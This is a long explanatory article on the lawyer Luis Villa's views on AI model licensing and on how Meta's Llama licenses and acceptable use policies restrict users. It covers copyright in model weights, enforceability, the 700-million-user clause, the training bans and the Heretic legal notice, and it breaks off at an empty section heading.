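# Luis Villa, Meta's Llama licenses and the open-washing of AI models

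## Who Luis Villa is and how Meta has licensed Llama

Llama is a family of large language models (AI systems that generate text) that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released since February 2023. Developers can download the models and run them on their own machines, and Meta advertises them as open source. Many people who work on open source software reject that description because Meta's licenses limit who may use the models and for what purposes. Critics use the term "open-washing" for calling a release open or open source when its terms or missing parts do not justify the name. Luis Villa is an American lawyer with a long career in open source licensing. Since 2022 he has written and spoken about how developers license AI models and what "open" should mean for such models.

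### Villa's career

Villa came to law from programming. In TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 756 Transcript* (2023), an interview for a podcast about open source, he says he double-majored in political science and computer science at Duke University between 1996 and 2001. *Luis Villa*, an author profile for an open source magazine, lists some early work maintaining an operating system for Lego Mindstorms robots and doing quality assurance for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux. As an attorney at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, he led the revision of the Mozilla Public License, one of the standard open source licenses. His own site, lu.is, also lists a period at the law firm Greenberg Traurig, where his clients included Facebook, Amazon and Google. His work for Facebook, now Meta, came well before Llama existed.

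He then joined the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, as deputy general counsel and later became head of community engagement. After that he co-founded Tidelift, which collects money from large businesses and pays it to the maintainers of the open source packages they depend on. Much of Tidelift's work concerned licensing. Villa said on FLOSS Weekly that maintainers mostly want to copy a license into a text file and never think about it again, whereas businesses care about it a lot. Sonar, a code-quality company, announced in December 2024 that it would buy Tidelift, and Villa is now Sonar's vice president of legal for product and policy. He also counsels the company's AI team, according to LexLab's *Luis Villa*, a university profile.

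Villa's volunteer posts are equally relevant. He sits on the board of Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known licenses for text and images. He previously sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, and chaired its licensing committee.

### Licenses, the Open Source Definition and open weights

Copyright gives the author of a program control over copying and changing it. A license is the author's permission for other people to do those things, usually on conditions. In *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, the Open Source Initiative's transcript of an October 2022 panel, Kit Walsh, an attorney at the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described a license as an area of certainty. Users who follow the terms know that the person who granted the license has no claim against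 them. Walsh added that nobody needs a license for a use that does not infringe copyright, such as a fair use under American law, and that an author's conditions cannot prevent such a use.

The Open Source Definition (OSD) is OSI's list of ten criteria for software licenses. Interconnects' *The koan of an open-source LLM* lists their headings, from free redistribution to technological neutrality. The fifth is "No Discrimination Against Persons or Groups" and the sixth is "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor". A license fails the fifth if it excludes arms manufacturers and the sixth if it forbids using the program in a weapon, even if its author has good motives.

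The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its rule against restricting fields of use in a July 2023 statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It argues that nobody can know beforehand what a program will be useful for, and that the Linux kernel could spread to medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its license ruled out no uses. At the 2022 panel, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, said that early free software authors knew their code might end up in a weapon but decided that restrictions would slow computer science down and achieve very little.

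OSI wrote the definition for software, and a language model has parts that an ordinary program lacks. Training produces billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text the model generates. The first LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion parameters to 65 billion. A model has open weights if people can download these numbers, even if the license restricts their use or the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Meta releases Llama's weights but not its dataset or training process, the Linux news site It's FOSS reports. Outsiders might want much more than the weights. The European Open Source AI Index, which includes several versions of Llama, rates openness on 14 dimensions of availability, documentation and access.

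Villa has discussed how useful a model's weights are on their own. On FLOSS Weekly, he called models opaque blobs that are open in the sense that anybody can "poke at the numbers", and in some ways easier to modify than source code. When the host complained that image generators could not draw an AM radio tower without covering it in dishes, Villa replied that someone who did not know an AM tower from an FM one would never think to check for that bias, even in an open model.

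In early 2025, in a blog post that precedes *Three LLM-assisted projects* on lu.is, Villa sorted the benefits of openness by who needs them most. Developers want to modify a system, scientists to replicate it, governments to understand it well enough to regulate it, and businesses to reuse it cheaply. He wrote that weights are enough for most developers and many businesses, but that replication and transparency require attention to the data. He did not apply this scheme to Llama, but it implies that a release without a dataset would serve a developer fairly well and a scientist or regulator badly.

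### How Meta has licensed Llama

Meta announced the first LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It released the code for running the model under the GPLv3, a long-established open source license, but gave out the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, according to the Wikipedia article *Llama (language model)*. Researchers had to agree to a noncommercial license to get them. About a week later, a download link for the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, and users put copies on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, but people who had not agreed to the license already had the weights.

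In July 2023, Meta changed course and wrote a custom license for Llama 2. This Llama community license opened the model to the general public and most businesses. The headline of *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, called it an "Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals" license. Meta has revised the license for later versions of Llama.

| Model | Release | License for the weights |
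|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Noncommercial research license, on application |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Llama 2 Community License |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Llama 3 Community License |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License |

Each Llama version has its own license, so a verdict on one does not necessarily apply to the next. In 2023, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 open source. After the terms changed, OSI reviewed them again and found in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licenses for the 3.x models also failed the Open Source Definition. The encyclopedia site Surf Wiki lists Llama 4 as "source-available", a term for software that people can obtain but may not use freely.

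### What Villa has said about AI licenses

Villa's public record on the subject predates Llama, since the OSI panel met on October 13, 2022, four months before Meta announced the first model. The panel also included Kit Walsh; Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons; and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face who had helped draft the newest Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). These are public model licenses that center on behavioral-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of a model, such as harassment or surveillance.

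The panelists disagreed about how much such clauses could achieve. Kat Walsh said she had once thought copyright licenses could build social norms but had grown skeptical, partly because many of the people who think about norms have never read the licenses. Muñoz Ferrandis conceded that no license gives its author full control over what happens downstream, but he considered it a gain if the terms deterred some misuse.

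Villa thought the effectiveness of a license depended on who the user was. License terms, he said, are "most effective against large entities with legal departments" and do little about individual bad actors. Some of what people want to control in AI is the conduct of governments and large companies, and a license may regulate them very effectively because their lawyers read it. He contrasted this with a license that prohibits people from making pornography with an image generator.

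Even so, Villa thought the model card, the standard document that describes a model's strengths and limitations, probably mattered much more in AI than the license. He credited the point to Muñoz Ferrandis. A license can only set guardrails, while a model card allows for more nuanced decisions. Villa compared the model card to jury selection. He had recently answered a jury summons and watched a court spend two weeks choosing jurors, much of it on their biases, since nobody can second-guess the verdict afterward.

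Villa said developers keep using licenses out of habit and convenience. Putting one text file in a directory is easy, and for years the open source community told programmers that a copyright license was how to control what others did with their work. He took some of the blame for that norm and said that AI was now exposing its limits. He also said AI practitioners were far more concerned with ethical questions than software developers had been in the 1990s. He expected this concern to fade as the field grew and said he had no good conclusions to draw from the difference, but it helps explain why AI developers wanted use restrictions that an earlier generation had deliberately refused.

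After the panel, Villa, among other work on the subject, analyzed the RAIL licenses in more detail than any other AI license and wrote a newsletter, "Open(ish) Machine Learning News". In *What is this site?*, he explains the odd name by saying that formal definitions of "open" have focused too much on intellectual property licensing, and that he wanted to consider community, governance, ethics and business too. In a passage that OE Global's *Tagged Cooltech* quotes, he promised to try very hard not to gatekeep over the word.

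Villa has said little on record about Llama. His most direct comment comes from the FLOSS Weekly interview of November 1, 2023, a little over three months after Llama 2's release. He was explaining that the intuitions of open source people can mislead them about AI because the hardware it needs makes it, for now, a field for powerful companies. He said that Facebook calls its AI open, but not in a sense that "any of us would recognize", and that it can sort of get away with this because it has the hardware to train good models. The software-generated transcript garbles the middle of the sentence, but the rest leaves little doubt about what he meant. The remark is good evidence that he rejected Meta's label in 2023, but he named neither Llama nor any license term, so it is unclear which part of the release he objected to.

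Villa also took part in an Open Source Initiative (OSI) webinar with Daniel McDuff, Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee. OSI's undated announcement and summary of the webinar, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, named Llama 2 and the research model Bloom as high-profile projects with behavioral-use clauses. According to the summary, some people argue for keeping "open source" undiluted and calling restricted models something else, perhaps "responsible source". OSI did not report whether Villa agreed. His blog posts from 2023 to about the end of 2025 do not discuss Llama's license.

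A later interview somewhat complicates the 2023 remark. In Intel's 2024 podcast *Open Source is Critical Infrastructure*, Villa said the older generation cannot just "wag our fingers" at things that are not open source. The number of people involved has grown a thousandfold or more, and somebody has to do the hard work of explaining open source to them again. He was talking about open source in general, but the point would apply to people who do no more than object to Meta's use of the term.

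His analysis of RAIL can still inform a judgment of Llama, because in each case a developer offers a model to the public on condition that users refrain from a list of activities. Arguments about whether such a condition binds anybody, or whether users can tell what it forbids, apply to both. Extending his analysis to Llama is an inference, however, and any resulting verdict should not be credited to Villa.

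Meta's license also differs from RAIL licenses in some ways. RAIL licenses are public templates that other developers can adopt, and Muñoz Ferrandis told the panel that the one he worked on grew out of the ethical charter of BigScience, the research collaboration behind Bloom. Meta wrote its license for its own models and keeps the forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy. It also added commercial terms unrelated to harmful conduct. Interconnects' *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* identifies two in the Llama 2 license. One requires companies with 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the other limits what developers may do with Llama in connection with other large language models. The closest point in Villa's record to these terms is his 2022 one about legal departments, which companies with 700 million users have.

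## Checking whether the license binds and whom it shuts out

In his analysis of the RAIL licenses, posted on Sonar's website, Villa raised the preliminary question of whether anyone can license a model at all. He was writing about Bloom and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the same question applies to Meta, which can attach conditions only to a permission that users need or to an agreement they have made.

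### Whether copyright covers the weights

Copyright protects creative expression but not facts or data. Villa granted that choosing the parameters for a training run takes some creativity. But the run produces an "n-dimensional vector, incomprehensible to human minds", which he thought made a model much closer to data than to a creative work. If somebody accused him of violating a model license, he wrote, his first defense would probably be that he didn't need one. He presented this as a doubt rather than settled law. He also saw no clear way for a license to get around the problem. Some data licenses have tried, but he considered them arguably "more binding in spirit than in the letter of the law".

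Developers can respond that copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of data, and that the people who train a model choose its training data. But a training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them to improve the model's predictions, and no person decides what any one of them should be.

Recent scholarship tends to agree with Villa. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, finds no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights, but considers protection unlikely because copyright requires a human author. It takes that reasoning from a law journal article by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, so the two are not independent support. *Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes weights as "neither expressive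 works nor discrete inventions", which would mean they fit poorly under both copyright and patent law.

The doubt covers only part of a Llama release. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) covers the weights, the documentation, and the code for training and running the model, and courts treat source code as copyrightable. Developers therefore need Meta's permission to copy its code, but they could try Villa's defense if they ran the weights on independently written software instead. Meta's lawyers seem to have allowed for the uncertainty, since the license grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which of those rights covers the weights.

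### What accepting the terms adds

Meta also wrote the license as a contract, so it does not depend on copyright alone. A person accepts it by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the release. California law governs the agreement, and only California courts may hear disputes about it.

Copyright binds anyone who copies a protected work, whether or not they have seen a license, but a contract binds only those who accepted it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta and clicks the button has plainly accepted the terms. Someone who gets the weights from a stranger's server may never have seen them, so Meta would have to argue that using the files amounted to acceptance. To address this, Meta requires anyone who passes Llama on to include a copy of the agreement. That works only if each person in the chain complies, which Meta cannot count on after a leak like the first LLaMA's.

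Meta might also gain little by suing for breach. Contract damages usually compensate for a loss, and Meta could struggle to show one because it charges nothing for Llama under this license. It can terminate the license of a user who breaks any term, and that user must then delete the files.

Some scholars doubt that courts should enforce such terms even against people who accepted them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examined the conditions that AI developers attach to models and their outputs. They found many examples of users regularly breaking these conditions, and they see compelling reasons for many of them to be unenforceable. They object that the conditions discourage good-faith research, limit competition and "create quasi-copyright ownership where none should exist". The last objection is a version of Villa's doubt,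 because if the law leaves weights free to copy, a developer that forbids copying by contract gets much the same control anyway. American courts sometimes reject contract claims for that reason, under a doctrine called copyright preemption.

Henderson and Lemley admit that their position would leave developers with even fewer tools against harmful misuse. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to restrict. But not all legislatures share their skepticism about license terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models.

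None of this scholarship reports a ruling that settles whether the license is binding. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) notes that courts have not tested behavioral-use clauses, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the enforceability of license terms for open-weight models "often limited". This uncertainty matters less to a large company than to a hobbyist, because a company that clicked "I Accept" would be easy to identify and would have to defend an untested theory in court to keep using the model. Such a company would be prudent to treat the license as binding.

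### Why the license does not bind Meta

Villa's other main worry in the RAIL post was whether a model license can bind everyone equally. He compared models with software under a copyleft license, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. When many developers write such a program together, each holds copyright in a part of it, and changing the license requires their agreement. Mozilla took years to change its license, and the consensus is that nobody could change the Linux kernel's. Villa considered this inconvenience a protection. Large and small contributors alike have to respect the license because none of them could rewrite the program from scratch.

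A company with enough money and access to the source code can retrain a model from scratch. Villa could not see how the license on the old version would bind whoever trained the new one. Large parties can reject the license "for merely the cost of retraining", which makes it hard to trust them as equal partners in a community. While he was drafting the post, a small dispute broke out over version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. An executive of Stability AI, the company behind the model, seemed to discuss a release without mentioning being bound by the licenses of earlier versions.

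Stable Diffusion's later history supports him. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, the model first came out with behavioral-use restrictions, then moved to an open source license, then back to a RAIL license. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put such restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license, a permissive open source license.

The argument is even stronger for Llama. Meta owns the models and licenses them to others, so it has no terms to escape and would not need to retrain anything. Developers who modify Llama own their modifications, but the license does not require anyone to share them, so Llama does not build up the shared ownership that ties Linux's contributors together. Outsiders cannot take the exit Villa described either, because without Meta's dataset and training process they could train a comparable model but could not recreate Llama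 itself.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concludes that companies like Meta can stop releasing models, or add restrictions to future licenses, at any time. Meta added duties to name and credit Llama in 2024, but later dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other models. In September 2026, it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta could still go back to a custom license for its next model.

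Meta can set new terms for future versions of Llama, but it cannot rewrite the licenses it has already granted. The Llama 2 license lasts until someone terminates it. Meta may do so only for a breach, though the license also ends automatically if the licensee brings certain lawsuits. The RAIL licenses that Villa analyzed had a clause under which users were to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. He called it in some ways the most radical clause in the license. Meta's license has no such clause, so a company can keep running an old version of Llama on the old terms.

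### Who has to ask Meta for permission

The best-known exclusion in the Llama license applies to companies that had more than 700 million monthly active users when the model was released. They must request a separate license, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and they have no rights under the Llama license until Meta agrees. This rule conflicts with the Open Source Definition's ban on discriminating against persons or groups.

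Meta makes the count only once for each Llama version, using the calendar month before that version's release date. Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, so its test uses the figures for June 2023. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has the same wording with a version date of April 5, 2025, so the relevant month is March 2025.

A firm with 400 million users in June 2023 and 800 million in March 2025 could use Llama 2 without Meta's permission, however large it later became, because it was under the limit in June 2023. It would need permission for Llama 4 because it was over the limit in March 2025. A firm that shrank from 800 million to 400 million over the same period would need permission for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. A company founded in 2024 had no users in June 2023, so it passes the Llama 2 test permanently unless an affiliate was over the limit.

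Secondary accounts often get this wrong. ConductAtlas' *700 Million MAU Commercial Threshold*, a page on a site that tracks company terms, says the standard license lapses when a product built on Llama 3 reaches 700 million users. That misstates both the date and what Meta counts. The license counts users of all the products and services of the company and its affiliates, including those unrelated to Llama. The examples in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* include people who use a website, a software application or a hardware device. A phone maker could therefore exceed the limit without offering any AI product.

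The wording on affiliates is less clear. The license refers to the users of the licensee "or" its affiliates, but it does not define an affiliate and gives no rule for counting a person who uses two of a group's products. Meta's FAQ mentions "your (and your affiliates')" products, which suggests that the user counts should be added together. If so, a large company could not avoid the rule by having a small subsidiary download the model.

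A startup that outgrew the limit after June 2023 would not lose Llama 2, though an early description by Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative suggested it would. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, quoted him as describing a license that excludes Amazon, Google and other giants, as well as anyone whose "startup grows as big". Maffulli prefaced this with "when read superficially", so he may have been describing how the clause looks rather than what it does. His underlying objection was that open source lets people decide how to use a technology without having to deal with another party. That objection still applies, because a fast-growing startup would have to ask Meta's permission for each new version once it was over the limit.

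Few companies are that large. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, named TikTok, WeChat and Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users. A Gartner analyst told Robison that the clause seemed designed to keep big competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Even those companies may use Llama if they receive it as part of someone else's "integrated end user product", because the license waives the size test in that case.

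ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in July 2026 Meta removed the 700 million limit from the terms of its Llama API, a service that runs the models on Meta's own computers. The change did not amend the licenses for downloaded weights, which are separate from the API terms.

The license also shuts out some users regardless of their size. Any licensee, such as a publisher, loses the license on the day it sues Meta or anybody else over a claim that Llama or its outputs infringe the licensee's own intellectual property. Meta also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.

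### Using Llama to train other models

Developers often use one language model to improve another, for instance by having the first write thousands of examples for the second to learn from. The Llama 2 license forbids using the model "or any output or results" to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. The Llama 3 license had the same ban and an equivalent exception.

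In its FAQ, Meta extends the ban to training any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the license mentions only large language models. A developer who used Llama 2's answers to train a small spam filter would break the ban as described in the FAQ, but probably wouldn't violate the license they accepted.

A ban on outputs would be even harder to enforce than one on weights. Copyright may not cover the text a model generates either, so Meta would have to rely mainly on the contract. But someone who trained a model on Llama's answers from a public website might never have agreed to any terms.

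Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell compared the two agreements in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found that the whole subsection had been removed. The licenses for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 don't include it either, so accounts that describe a ban in the current license are out of date. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* mentions a prohibition on training competing models "above a certain scale", but none of these licenses contains such a limit.

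| Version | Release date | Month of the user count | Improving other language models | Start of a new model's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | Forbidden | No rule |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | March 2024 | Forbidden | "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | June 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | Allowed | "Llama" |

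Meta replaced the ban with a requirement to credit Llama. A developer who uses Llama 3.1 or a later version, or its outputs, to create or improve an AI model must put "Llama" at the beginning of the new model's name if they distribute the model or make it available. Meta gives the example of a developer who has Llama 3.1 generate a synthetic dataset and trains a separate model on it. The requirement covers that model even though it may contain no part of Llama.

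The naming rule was not new in 3.1. Llama 3 already required "Llama 3" at the start of a derived model's name, but its license also banned using its outputs to train unrelated language models. Llama 2 had no naming rule and gave developers no trademark license, so they could use Meta's names only as needed to describe and redistribute the model. Later licenses let developers use the "Llama" mark solely to comply with the naming rule, and any goodwill from that use belongs to Meta. Since 3.1, a rival may train on Llama's outputs, but a public release would have to advertise Meta's brand. Few competitors would want that for a flagship product, so the naming rule may deter some of the companies that the ban did.

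Developers who distribute Llama itself, or a product containing it, must also supply a copy of the license and "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface, blog post, about page or documentation. Meta would accept the phrase in the first few sentences of an about page but not in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article. Copies of the model must also include a text file with Meta's copyright notice. The Llama 3 license required a similar label on any product that "uses" the model, and version 3.1 narrowed this to products that contain it.

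These duties shut nobody out, and a company can meet most of them in an afternoon. It does have to track which version it uses, because moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 adds a right to train other models and requires a different badge.

### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In 2026, a firm representing Meta emailed a legal notice to the small Heretic Free Software Project, which had published modified versions of Llama. The project removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

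The legal basis for Meta's notice is not public. AI Productivity reported that nobody had fully disclosed the claims and guessed that the notice "likely" concerned Llama's custom license. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* treats the episode as an intellectual property matter but does not identify a clause or a copyright claim either. The notice is therefore not proof that Meta enforces any particular term.

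A project may comply only to avoid the expense of a lawsuit, so Heretic's compliance does not establish that Meta was right. No court ruled on whether anyone needs a license for the weights. The episode qualifies Villa's 2022 remark that license terms work best against large entities with legal departments, because a volunteer project with a public name and public repositories can also be an easy target for a letter.

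Meta got the files taken down, but Heretic cooperated little beyond that. In a sarcastic statement, Heretic pointed out that Meta itself faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had created Llama. The project then opened a mirror on Codeberg, a code-hosting platform in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider.

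## Checking the acceptable use policy

Meta limits who may use Llama. It also limits what users may do with it, through an acceptable use policy that the license makes part of the contract. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, requires users to follow the policy, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement", so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the license.

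### What the policy forbids

Each Llama version has its own policy. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has four groups of forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has five, along with some additions to the older groups.

| Group | Examples | Added by Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law or violating other people's rights | Violence, harassment, discrimination in hiring or housing, malware | Getting around usage restrictions or safety measures |
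| Activities that risk death or bodily harm | Military uses, weapons, illegal drugs, operating critical infrastructure | Uses covered by American laws on biological and chemical weapons |
| Intentionally deceiving others | Fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam | Nothing |
| Failing to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers | | Nothing |
| Using Llama with tools designed for unlawful content or harmful conduct | | The whole group |

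Much of this conduct is already illegal. The second group also prohibits some lawful, useful work. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company considering Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. The policy prohibits that, though the company could use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid.

The policy also bars Europeans from using Llama 4's multimodal models, although this is not a rule about conduct. According to the FAQ, someone who lives in the EU may use these models at work for a company based outside the EU, but not for a personal project.

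### Whether Meta can change the policy later

Meta cannot rewrite a Llama license it has already granted, but it might be able to change what licensees may do by updating the acceptable use policy. The Llama 2 and Llama 4 policies both give a Meta web address for the "most recent copy". It is unclear from either policy whether a new copy binds people who accepted an old one.

Meta could argue that users knew it might update the policy when they agreed to it. A licensee could reply that they agreed to the text as it stood that day, and that one party cannot add duties to a finished contract by editing a web page. The licensee probably has the better argument, since neither policy has users accept future changes. A careful company would still save a dated copy of the policy when it downloads the model.

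### The exception to the military ban

On November 1, 2024, Daily Maverick (2024) carried a Reuters story about Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, who had used Llama to build a chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and violated the policy. The same month, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on national security.

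Meta later extended this access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and their private partners, according to MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*. One pilot with the US Army aimed to speed up routine repairs. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) describes a September 2025 arrangement that made Llama easier for every federal department to get.

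The reported exception is real, but Meta did not write it into the rules. The Llama 4 policy came out five months after Clegg's announcement and still bans military uses and espionage, with no exemption for any government. Meta handles exceptions privately, and its FAQ invites government agencies, their partners, researchers and others to email a request if the policy forbids what they want to do. It considers each request individually. A defense contractor would be wise to get written permission rather than rely on a press release.

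### Who will obey

In his Sonar post, Villa asked, among other things, who would obey the RAIL licenses' lists of forbidden uses. As at the 2022 panel, he expected licenses to restrain large companies but not criminals, who already ignore rules with more serious penalties. He thought the companies would look for loopholes but would also try to at least appear compliant.

Villa illustrated the difference with two RAIL clauses. He thought the ban on providing medical advice would probably have some effect because hospitals, device makers and national health systems have large compliance teams. He expected the ban on harassment to be "completely ineffective". Serial harassers don't read license agreements, and software authors are badly placed to enforce the terms against them.

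The harassment example applies directly to Llama, since Meta bans the same conduct and harassers have no more reason to read its policy. The medical example applies less well, because Meta forbids only the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine and other professions. A hospital whose licensed doctors consult Llama before advising a patient would not violate the policy, and the clause adds little to what the law already requires of hospitals. Meta's infrastructure ban fits Villa's reasoning better. An electric utility also has compliance staff, and the ban could stop it from doing something that would otherwise be legal.

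Villa's argument depends on the user having something to lose in court, and ChatBIT suggests that a large organization may not. Military institutes in China are not small, but they have little reason to fear a lawsuit in California.

Meta would also have to find out about a violation. It says in its FAQ that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless somebody publishes them or sends them to Meta. The policy lists an email address for reporting violations. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies. Even *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, which favors behavioral-use clauses, calls the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A code scanner can detect that a program contains a certain model but may not reveal how people use it.

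### What the words mean

Villa pointed out that criminal and product liability laws typically run to hundreds of pages, and that courts have written thousands more interpreting them. A license that compresses these laws and rulings into one page is a "diet" version, too broad in some places and too narrow in others. Llama's policy has the same problem, since it covers fraud, defamation and employment discrimination in a line or two each.

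Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, made a similar objection to Llama 2. Vaughan-Nichols (who misspells her name as "Sadler") quotes her calling the prohibitions "very expansively written" and open to subjective application. She asked whether a mass email could count as spam, and whether reasonably critical writing could count as defamation. She had also noticed no public drafting or comment process. Meta kept the bans on spam and defamation in the Llama 4 policy without defining either term.

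Meta's FAQ defines disinformation, but the definition makes matters worse. The policy bans disinformation under a heading about intentional deception, whereas the FAQ includes inaccurate information that "does" mislead, even without intent. If a news site publishes a Llama-written summary with an honest mistake and readers believe the mistake, the site has spread disinformation according to the FAQ but has not intentionally deceived anybody.

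Lawyers disagree about whether vagueness makes such terms unenforceable. Kate Downing, who writes about open licensing, argued that it probably makes some of the RAIL restrictions unenforceable. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied that American contract law has no such rule. Courts routinely interpret unclear promises, using dictionaries and evidence about context. They can declare a whole contract void if it is hopelessly indefinite, but they rarely do, and the user would then have no license.

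Mitchell's account is more persuasive, partly because it explains how companies behave. The programmer Douglas Crockford once released software on the condition that people use it for good, not evil. According to Crockford, IBM's lawyers took the condition seriously and repeatedly asked for waivers. Mitchell argued that vague terms have "splash damage" because cautious companies also avoid lawful uses that fall near the line. If so, the ambiguity that worried Sandler burdens careful users the most and does little to restrain the people Meta most wants to stop.

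### Whether the duties reach end users

Most Llama users reach it through another company's website or app and never download it. The RAIL licenses that Villa reviewed require a developer's users to comply with the license as well. He found this requirement reasonable but hard to make enforceable because there are so many kinds of interface and legal system.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell identified gaps in the license's drafting. Developers must put the restrictions into their agreements as an "enforceable provision", but the license doesn't specify who can enforce it or whether anybody must. Developers must also require users to "comply" with the restrictions, but the license doesn't clearly require developers to get users' agreement. Mitchell imagined one group releasing a model, a company improving it, and somebody using the improved version to harass him. He couldn't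 tell whether he or the original group could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to.

Meta tries to reach end users in two ways. The policy treats anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 as having agreed to it, but that is a weak basis for a contract with a chatbot visitor who has never seen it. The licensee also promises not to "allow others to use" Llama for forbidden purposes, though Meta does not explain what counts as allowing. A company that knows a customer is using its chatbot to harass someone and does nothing has probably broken the promise. It is less clear whether a company that never checks has done so. The safest course is to copy the bans into the product's own terms of service and close the accounts of people who violate them.

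Many developers seem not to check a model's acceptable use policy. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licenses of about 9,000 popular Hugging Face models with those of Python programs on GitHub that call them. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links they found between a model and a program violated the model's license. In most of these cases, a program under a permissive license used a model with a machine-learning license, the category that includes use restrictions. Only 0.4% of the programs that used such models kept the machine-learning terms.

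The researchers compared licenses, not what people did with the models, so these figures do not measure misconduct. They may also overstate the number of license breaches. A programmer who publishes code that fetches Llama from Hugging Face has arguably not distributed Llama, and can license their own code as they like. The violation rate also depends on which compatibility rules are applied. It fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues used the European Union's rules, which do not account for machine-learning licenses. The study is stronger evidence that someone who reads only a program's license will rarely learn that the model inside it forbids certain uses.

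The restrictions also tend to disappear when developers modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licenses tended to shift from restrictive terms, including Llama's, toward permissive and copyleft ones.

### Whether models under different lists can be combined

RAIL licenses list forbidden uses in an appendix that each project can edit. Villa wondered whether each edited appendix created a separate license, and whether developers could mix or chain models with different appendices. His "knee-jerk reaction" was that this variation would cause conflicts, but he thought it might also speed up improvement and warned against standardizing too early.

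McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues worried more about confusion in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024). They compared 77 clauses from several licenses, including Llama 2's, and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. The licenses' restrictions overlapped heavily on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law but varied on medicine and military use. They concluded that a product built from models under different licenses would most likely have to follow the stricter set.

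Perhaps neither list is stricter overall, but a product that uses models under both must follow both. If a product combined Llama 4 with a model under the RAIL license Villa discussed, Llama's policy would bar it from operating a power grid and the RAIL license would bar it from providing medical advice. A developer can comply by avoiding everything that either list bans. But each added model brings another document to check, and Meta's own policies differ from one Llama version to the next.

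### How the policy fits with public law

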